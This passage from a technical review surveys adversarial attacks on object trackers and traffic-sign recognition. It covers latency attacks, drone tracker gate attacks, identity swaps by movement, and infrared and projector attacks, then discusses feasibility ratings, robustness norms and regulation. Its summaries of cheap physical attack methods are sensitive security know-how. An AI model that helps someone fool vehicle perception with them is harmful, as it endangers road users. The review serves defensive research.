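The researchers then fed the measured delays into the Apollo driving system in a simulator. Across four trackers and two traffic scenarios, the simulated car crashed in 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for the earlier attacks and none without an attack. Each combination had only ten runs, and the simulator received a model of the delay instead of altered camera images.

*SlowTrack* has no fixed budget and instead adds the L2 norm to its objective as a penalty, much like the early attacks on classifiers. The average reported norm is about 0.021, which is presumably an average per value. It can't be an ordinary L2 distance for a whole image on a 0 to 1 scale, since that would amount to changing a single value by five grey levels. Even as an average per value, it isn't the smallest change that causes a given delay.

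Part of the delay in older detectors came from non-maximum suppression, a step that compares candidate boxes and removes duplicates. Newer detectors skip this step and take the same time however many objects they report. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes the threat. They attacked three such detectors on KITTI, a dataset of real driving video, and measured processing times on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. The adversary knows the detector and adds the same precomputed change to every frame.

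The detector's own time stayed constant to within 1%, and the tracker slowed down instead. At their main L-infinity budget of 8/255, the total time with a tracker called ByteTrack rose by a factor of between 1.09 and 1.47, depending on the detector. No frame missed the deadline of 33 milliseconds. Larger budgets had much larger effects, as the results for the YOLOv10 detector show:

| Budget | ByteTrack: slowdown | ByteTrack: missed deadlines | OC-SORT: slowdown | OC-SORT: missed deadlines |
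|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.02× | 0% | 1.00× | 0% |
| 8/255 | 1.47× | 0% | 2.11× | 0% |
| 16/255 | 2.59× | 0% | 4.37× | 17% |
| 32/255 | 6.90× | 62% | 13.54× | 100% |

Gu and colleagues describe 8/255 as imperceptible and treat 32/255 as a stress test, although people in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment spotted most photographs altered at 8/255. Faint changes slowed the tracker measurably, but it missed deadlines only with stronger ones. The slowdown at a given budget also varied between runs. For one detector at 8/255, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.22 across separately computed changes and sets of frames.

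Limiting how many detections enter the tracker restores most of the lost speed. With a cap of ten, the slowdown for the RT-DETR detector fell from 1.08 to 1.01, but the cap admitted only 42% of the detections in unaltered video. A tracker that runs slightly late may well be safer than one that ignores more than half of the detections. Gu and colleagues did not measure tracking accuracy or test an adversary who knows about the cap, so the trade-off is still unclear.

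### Drone trackers without a Kalman filter

Many drones use a different kind of tracker, which follows a single object by comparing a picture of it from the first frame with a region around its last known location. To save power, some recent versions skip layers of their neural network when the image looks easy. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these trackers by changing which layers run.

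A gate computes a score and activates a layer only if the score exceeds a threshold. Near the threshold, a tiny change to the image can switch the layer on or off, making the network's internal output jump. No finite Lipschitz constant bounds such a jump, so the proof method that divides a margin by the steepest slope would certify a distance of zero. Liang and colleagues call this an inherent instability. But the argument applies to images at a gate's threshold, and experiments are still needed to measure how far a typical image is from one.

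In the attack by Liang and colleagues, the adversary uses the tracker's internal gate scores to train a separate network, which then produces a change for each frame. The L-infinity budget limits the change in each pixel value to 0.025 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about six grey levels. They tested the attack on six sets of drone video, measuring precision, which reflects how often the estimated location is close to the true one. On one set, DTB70, the precision of a tracker called AVTrack fell from 84.3% to 16.1%, while random noise only reduced it to 82.3%. SGLATrack fell from 84.4% to 11.1%, and LGTrack, which makes only three layers optional, fell from 84.0% to 47.7%.

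The gates seem to matter. AVTrack's precision under attack rose from 16.1% to 52.7% when Liang and colleagues removed the part of the objective that targets the gates.

In their examples, the track drifts away early and doesn't return. A tracker that searches around its last location can easily lose an object this way, since a wrong estimate moves the next search to the wrong place. But the adversary alters frame after frame, so the drift doesn't show whether the tracker could recover once the attack stopped, which the aerial study's resilience measure does test.

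Attacks with the same budget had very different effects on these trackers. At a budget of about 0.031, one earlier attack reduced AVTrack's precision on DTB70 by 14% and another by 78%. Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, tested four attacks on seven single-object trackers and found that changing the perturbation level may not significantly affect the tracking results. *TrackFlood*, however, found that the budget strongly affected delay, so a perturbation's norm can predict damage well for one attack aim and poorly for another.

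### Swapping identities without altering the image

Wang and colleagues limited physical movement instead of changes to pixels. Their adversary is a pedestrian or driver who is already being tracked and wants the system to transfer their identity number to someone else nearby. A surveillance system would then follow the wrong person, even though the detector works correctly throughout.

The weakness is in the matching step, which chooses the assignment with the smallest total mismatch between detections and predictions. Write $d(a, A)$ for the mismatch between the adversary's detection and the prediction of the adversary's track, and use $b$ and $B$ for the other person. The identities swap when

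$$d(a, B) + d(b, A) < d(a, A) + d(b, B).$$

Suppose the correct assignment has mismatches of 0.7 for the adversary and 0.2 for the other person, while the swapped one has 0.4 for each. The tracker chooses the swap because its total mismatch is lower (0.8 versus 0.9), even though the other person's match is worse. The adversary can create this situation by changing speed abruptly near the other person, because the Kalman filter assumes steady movement and predicts the wrong location.

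Wang and colleagues computed the adversary's movements in CARLA, limiting how far the adversary could move between frames. When the adversary had full knowledge of SORT, the attack succeeded in every simulated run. The same movements worked up to 93% of the time against five other trackers that the adversary knew nothing about. When people performed simplified versions of the movements in front of real cameras, without a computed path, the attack succeeded at most 45% of the time.

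This attack would have a payoff of zero in the aerial model because it doesn't alter any images. A detector that withstood every small change would still pass the misleading movements on to the tracker. The joint Kalman filters that the Liverpool group added as a defence may be vulnerable to a similar attack, since they also assign detections to the filters whose predictions fit best.

### Why the costs cannot be ranked

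| Study | Tracker and data | Adversary knows | What is limited | What is gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Kalman filters with YOLOv3, 20 road clips | Detector and tracker | Number of altered frames, within a patch | A track leaves its car, nearly always with three frames |
| Ma and colleagues, collision warning | Camera and radar filter, simulator | Filter | Squared change to camera measurements, sometimes with a cap | A late or false warning |
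| Wu and colleagues | Four SORT-type trackers, simulator | Detector | L-infinity, 8 per value | HOTA falls from about 55% to 16% with YOLOv3 |
| Ma and colleagues, *SlowTrack* | Four trackers, street and driving video | Detector | L2 as a penalty | Processing takes up to 1,082 ms for SORT on one card |
| Gu and colleagues | Four tracker families, KITTI | Detector | L-infinity, mainly 8/255 | Processing takes 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack |
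| Liang and colleagues | Three drone trackers, six video sets | Whole tracker | L-infinity, 0.025 | AVTrack's precision falls from 84.3% to 16.1% on DTB70 |
| Wang and colleagues | SORT and five others, simulator and real video | SORT, or nothing about the tracker | Movement between frames | Identities swap in 100% of SORT simulations |

None of these studies looks for the smallest pixel change, measured by a norm, that makes tracking fail. *Adversarial Tracking*, *TrackFlood* and the drone study set a fixed budget and report how much damage the attack does within it. The attack on collision warning minimises a norm, but in metres and metres per second. Jia and colleagues minimise the number of frames.

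The aerial tracker's robustness of 6.81 cannot be compared with a budget of 8/255, because the two measure change differently. The robustness figure adds up the changes to a few small windows in at most three frames, while the budget limits the change to each value separately in every frame of a video.

The budget tests in *TrackFlood* come closest to measuring a minimum. Missed deadlines first appeared at budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 with YOLOv10 and OC-SORT, and between 16/255 and 32/255 with ByteTrack. Those ranges apply to one attack, one computer and one kind of failure, and a better attack could lower them. To compare them with the aerial results, researchers would have to find the smallest total change that causes the same kind of track failure in both systems, using the same norm and pixel scale.

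## What real attackers pay, and what the norm is worth in a safety case

An adversary who has broken into an aircraft's camera feed can change a pixel by one grey level or by two hundred with the same command. The hard part is breaking in, which takes money, time, skill and access, and carries a risk of getting caught. A robustness of 6.81 measures none of these, so critics of norm-based research argue that such figures have little to do with security.

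### Realistic rules for an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined papers that propose defences against small changes. Well over fifty of them used the same rules: the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most epsilon in some norm. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product or service that somebody would want to attack under those rules. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit:

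| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change nobody can detect | No convincing example |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks innocent | A disguise that has to fool both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
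| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Only the first row resembles a norm limit. In the other cases, an attacker might prefer a less visible change but would still make a visible one. Viewers of the pirated match, for example, don't mind if the picture is cropped.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker with a given aim would choose this method. Researchers often motivate their work with the example of a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can coat the number plate with a clear spray that is supposed to overexpose the photograph.

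A driver who wants to escape the aerial tracker can simply stop, since the detector finds only moving vehicles, or wait under a bridge. Both tricks keep the filter from receiving the right detection, as digitally hiding the car would, but without altering an image.

The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to change nothing and hope the model makes a mistake. The aerial detector misses about one moving vehicle in nine, so this attack works in roughly 11% of frames. Some defences make it more effective. One photograph classifier trained for certification at 8/255 mislabelled nearly 43% of unaltered images.

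Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defended digit classifier that nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. They altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, and the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network. Both attacks exceed that limit, so they don't refute the defence's original claim, but they show that it covers little if the attacker only has to keep the digit legible.

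An adversary who edits surveillance video has more reason than most to avoid notice, since an operator may be watching. But the edit only has to look natural. If the adversary paints road over a car, the picture still looks ordinary, and an operator who wasn't already watching that car would have no reason to be suspicious.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Most known attacks on deployed systems are much cruder than those in research papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers rely on simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

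A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing samples, which experts then had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked at a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that people have known for decades.

This evidence could miss gradient attacks because the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, and a good gradient attack could make it wrong with high confidence. Incident databases also miss attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't settle whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

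*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about systems that detect network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim, so it isn't independent evidence, but it adds a plausible reason. Outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, and the model's operators don't intend outsiders to query it.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their systems, then compared the answers with the access that six common kinds of attack require. All six, including adversarial examples, were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed more access than attackers have, such as an unrealistic number of queries. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants partly through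 personal contacts and social media, so the survey is better evidence that some systems allow the access these attacks require than of how many do.

Research papers rarely report how much money or effort an attack takes. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human effort. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks, even within one contest. In a 2021 phishing challenge, the winning team used the fewest queries (320) but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker in a hurry would probably prefer the third-placed team's approach.

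Not all of this applies directly to a military tracker. Phishers send out huge numbers of cheap attacks and need only a few to work. A hostile state might spend years on a single surveillance system and would have no reason to reveal that it had succeeded.

### Infrared light and projectors

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, describes a physical attack that cost less than 50 dollars to build. In this work for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, they print a pattern of small squares on a transparent film and shine an infrared flashlight through it onto a traffic sign. People can't see the pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter can detect it, and many car cameras lack one because it makes images worse in low light.

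The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. A random search changes which squares block the light and keeps each change that moves the scores toward a wrong answer. Computing a pattern takes about four minutes, printing it costs around ten cents, and setting up the lamp takes tens of seconds. In digital tests, patterns computed on one classifier fooled a different one 56% to 77% of the time, so an attacker might not need access to the target.

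Zimmer and colleagues tried ten patterns for each aim with a stationary camera, and then drove past the sign. The figures for the moving car are shares of video frames:

| Setting | Speed limit read as lower | Speed limit read as higher | Stop sign read as speed limit | Any wrong sign | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdoors | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
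| Driving at 10 km/h | 99.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Driving at 30 km/h | 98.0% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 85.7% |

The attack mostly fails in bright light. The stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of a heavily overcast day. In simulation, the success rate for making a German speed limit sign look like the one for the lowest limit fell from 96% at 10 lux to 5% at 5,000 lux, and sunshine is far brighter than that. Zimmer and colleagues also tested their own classifiers, not the software in a production car. The 50-dollar cost doesn't include the attacker's labour.

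Earlier attacks used infrared lasers that cost thousands of dollars, and a precise infrared projector costs tens of thousands. A projector could cast the same pattern onto the same sign and change the camera image by the same amount. The price of an attack can therefore fall by a factor of several hundred while its norm stays the same. (This also counts against using prices alone, since they go out of date much faster than a distance does.)

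Muller, Man and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, attacked trackers directly. Their system, AttrackZone, projects visible noise onto walls, road signs or the back of a truck. It targets Siamese trackers, which, like the drone trackers, follow an object by comparing pictures of it. The attacker needs a portable projector, a view similar to the victim's, and any open-source Siamese tracker to compute the noise on. AttrackZone discards any pattern whose effect a Kalman filter would correct.

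In physical tests, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on average when Muller and colleagues prepared the noise in advance and 80.8% when they computed it on the spot. The attack typically took 0.3 to 3 seconds. The samples were small, with nine prepared attacks for each tracker used to compute the noise, and the road tests took place at night on quiet residential streets. Daylight would require a much more powerful projector. A car with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, would still detect the vehicle ahead after its camera tracker had lost it.

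When Muller and colleagues added the noise to recorded video instead of projecting it, the average change was below 15 grey levels per colour channel. They argue that the largest pixel change is not a useful measure for the physical attack. A digital attacker limited to changes of 15 levels can alter the sky and the sun, but a projector can't, so two attackers with the same norm limit can have very different options.

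### Commercial systems

These attacks worked on software the researchers chose. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) instead tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but this success didn't generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

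A likely reason is what the paper calls spatial memorization, which commercial systems commonly use. Once such a system has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign instead of starting again with each frame. To hide a sign, an attacker then has to succeed in practically every frame, the same difficulty that Jia and colleagues described for hiding a car from a road tracker. The design helps an attacker who fakes a sign, because fooling the system once may be enough. If each frame is an independent attempt with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 30 frames is 79%.

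Successive frames look alike, so their errors aren't independent. Still, the infrared pattern that hid a sign in 85.7% of frames at 30 kilometres an hour left it visible in about one frame in seven, which could well be enough for a system that remembers what it detected in earlier frames.

Other parts of the vehicle can also keep an error from affecting how it drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete driving system. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) fed altered images to several driving programs in a simulator. Attacks intended to stop the vehicle often worked on more than one program, while attacks with other aims needed more tailoring. The Liverpool group found the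 same distinction between a network's mistake and a system's failure in its aerial tracker.

### Rating an attack's feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cybersecurity for road vehicles, requires car makers to rate the feasibility of each attack they identify. One method it allows scores an attack's difficulty on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. An annex suggests a scale on which up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

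The two attacks compared here target a car's traffic-sign classifier, which takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the digital attack, the adversary knows the network's weights, breaks into the camera feed and shifts every value by 8 grey levels. In the projected attack, the adversary uses the infrared lamp and the published code. The points below follow the annex's scale, but choosing the levels takes judgement, so another assessor might choose differently.

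| | Digital attack | Infrared attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total and feasibility** | **40, very low** | **11, high** |
| L-infinity distance | 0.03 | 0.20 |
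| L2 distance | 1.7 | at least 3.2 |

The distances for the infrared attack are illustrative and use pixel values from 0 to 1. If the film blocks three quarters of the image and the lamp brightens the red channel by 0.2 in the remaining 256 pixels, the L2 distance is 0.2 × √256, or 3.2, before counting green and blue.

The digital attack is smaller by either norm, but the infrared attack is far easier to carry out. This difference in feasibility remains under fairly large changes to the ratings. If the digital attack took only a month, it would still have 27 points and very low feasibility. The infrared attack's rating is more sensitive to development time. Without the published code, an attacker might need up to six months to develop the attack, which would raise its total to 24 points and lower its feasibility from high to low.

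An attack on the aerial tracker would be rated about as difficult as the digital attacker's, or more difficult, since breaking into a military aircraft's systems is presumably harder than breaking into a parked car.

Risk depends on harm as well as feasibility, and the standard rates the two separately. The lamp affects one sign, whereas a break-in through a software update could affect a whole fleet. The five factors also don't fully cover the original objection, because they omit the risk of discovery and reflect money only indirectly, through equipment and expertise.

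### What the norm does measure

Even so, one can still defend the norm as a measure of how much an input must change before the network makes a mistake, though it doesn't measure the money or effort a real attack takes. A crash test is similarly useful for showing how a car behaves in a collision, even though it doesn't measure how often people crash.

For some disturbances, that margin is what an engineer needs. Suppose heat and compression can change each of a camera's readings by up to two grey levels, and a verifier proves that no change of up to 2/255 in L-infinity alters the label. The proof then covers every such error and any deliberate change of the same size, so the engineer doesn't need to know who would make the change or why.

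A norm also gives a verifier a precise set of images to check. Nobody can write down the set of all images that an attacker could produce for 50 dollars, but it may be possible to approximate the set for a particular attack. Zimmer and colleagues have a formula for what the camera sees when the film blocks a given set of squares. A verifier could in principle check every pattern of squares for a given brightness, and that proof would apply more directly to the actual attack than a proof about a norm. It would depend on the formula's accuracy and would also have to allow for a misaligned lamp.

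The other advantage is comparison. When two versions of a network are tested on the same images with the same norm and pixel scale, the distances show which one tolerates larger changes of that kind, but not which is more secure in general. Gilmer and colleagues recall that norm-limited examples began as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions apparently hadn't carried over.

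Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce that toy problem, co-wrote the critique but disagreed with part of it. His co-authors argue that more errors should only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He also defends research on small changes as basic science that may help security later, which seems right but is less help to someone who has to certify a particular product now.

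### Distance and random noise

For a linear classifier, the distance predicts how often random noise will cause an error. The calculation is the one behind randomised smoothing, run in reverse. If the boundary lies at an L2 distance $d$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects every value independently, an error occurs when the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary exceeds $d$. That part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many values the image has, so the error rate is

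$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $d = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the rate is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. A distance of 1 would give 15.9% and a distance of 3 would give 0.13%.

The formula also shows how much smaller an adversary's change can be than random noise. For a linear classifier with the tracker's 1,764 inputs, a distance of 0.1 and noise of 0.05 per value (about 13 grey levels), the ratio is again 2, so the error rate is again 2.3%. The noise has a total L2 size of about 0.05 × 42 = 2.1, but an adversary needs only 0.1, because almost all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the label.

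A neural network's boundary is curved, so the distance to it no longer determines the error rate. If the region with the correct label is a ball of radius 2 around the image, almost every noisy copy gets the wrong label, because noise with $\sigma = 1$ has a length of about 42 in the tracker's 1,764 dimensions. If the boundary is far away except for one thin spike that comes within 2 of the image, almost all noisy copies keep the correct label. The formula gives an error rate of 2.3% in both cases.

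Real networks may be closer to the linear case than these extremes. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier work on an artificial dataset, where the L2 distance to the nearest error was almost as large as the trained networks' error rates allowed. An adversary could reliably find an error even when the networks misclassified fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. They add that nobody had shown such a tight relationship for real images.

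The formula also needs the true minimal distance, but attacks like DeepFool return only an upper bound on it. If the attack finds a distance of 3 when the true one is 2, the predicted error rate is 0.13% instead of 2.3%, too low by a factor of 17.

Many disturbances in aerial video affect neighboring pixels together, unlike independent noise. Poor alignment shifts the whole image, and a cloud's shadow darkens a whole stretch of road. The size of the smallest successful attack can at best help predict errors from sensor noise. Tests with misaligned or shaded images would be a better guide to the other errors.

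### Weighting errors by how often they occur

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually needs an estimate of how often a component will fail. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021), Xingyu Zhao, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues proposed a way to derive such an estimate from local robustness.

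Their model divides the possible inputs into cells so small that all the images in a cell should have the same label. It then estimates how often each cell occurs in use, which engineers call the operational profile, and what share of the cell the classifier gets wrong. The probability of an error on a random input is

$$\sum_i q_i \lambda_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate inside it.

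Grouping the cells into three types of scene gives a simple example, with invented figures:

| Scene | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Shaded road | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Badly aligned frame | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |

The total is about 0.3%, and two thirds of it comes from the rarest scene. An engineer who looked only at the average distance to an error could easily miss this, because open roads would dominate the average.

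The minimal distance is related to $\lambda$ but can't replace it. If a verifier proves that no image in a cell changes the label, and the label is right, $\lambda$ is zero for that cell. If an attack finds an adversarial example there, $\lambda$ is above zero but might still be one in a billion. Estimating $\lambda$ takes sampling or another method that measures how common the errors are. The operational profile is also hard to estimate for images, because even a large collection of windows covers very little of a 1,764-dimensional space.

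The weighting works for accidents because their inputs arise without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an attacker chooses inputs to exploit them. In the example, an attacker who can cause bad alignment at will raises the error rate from 0.3% to 20%. One who can also choose the exact image needs only a single error anywhere in the cell, so even a $\lambda$ of one in a billion is no protection. A safety case therefore has to treat accidental errors and attacks separately. For attacks, it needs evidence about what an attacker can reach, such as a feasibility rating.

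### What standards and the law require

Neither the main standards nor the EU's AI Act sets a norm or a minimum distance that a vision system must achieve. They mostly tell developers to choose suitable measures and justify them.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, comes closest to the methods in this field. It explains how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques. The developer states a property, such as a label that stays the same for all images within a certain L-infinity distance of the original, and selects a method that can prove it. The standard lets the developer choose the set of inputs and gives no minimum size for it.

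Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, manufacturers start from what could go wrong with the whole vehicle, derive safety requirements for the AI component from those hazards, and build an argument that the component meets them. A certified distance could serve as evidence in that argument, but the specification doesn't require one or specify how large it should be.

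In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It classifies attacks by when in the system's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers both physical attacks and attacks that minimise a norm. It is voluntary and sets no threshold.

In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers and suggested four criteria for scoring defences, none based on distance: whether a defence works in real time, adapts to new threats, is interpretable and uses few resources.

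Article 15 of the AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording doesn't limit the size of the change, so it covers the infrared lamp as well as a faint digital alteration. It also nearly matches the broad definition of an adversarial example that Gilmer and colleagues adopted.

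These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain kinds of law enforcement and the safety of road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

Many vehicle trackers will fall outside Article 15 even then. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15 also does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, including many drones, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under existing vehicle and aviation laws. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for robustness, so these could still bring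 a norm and a threshold into the rules.
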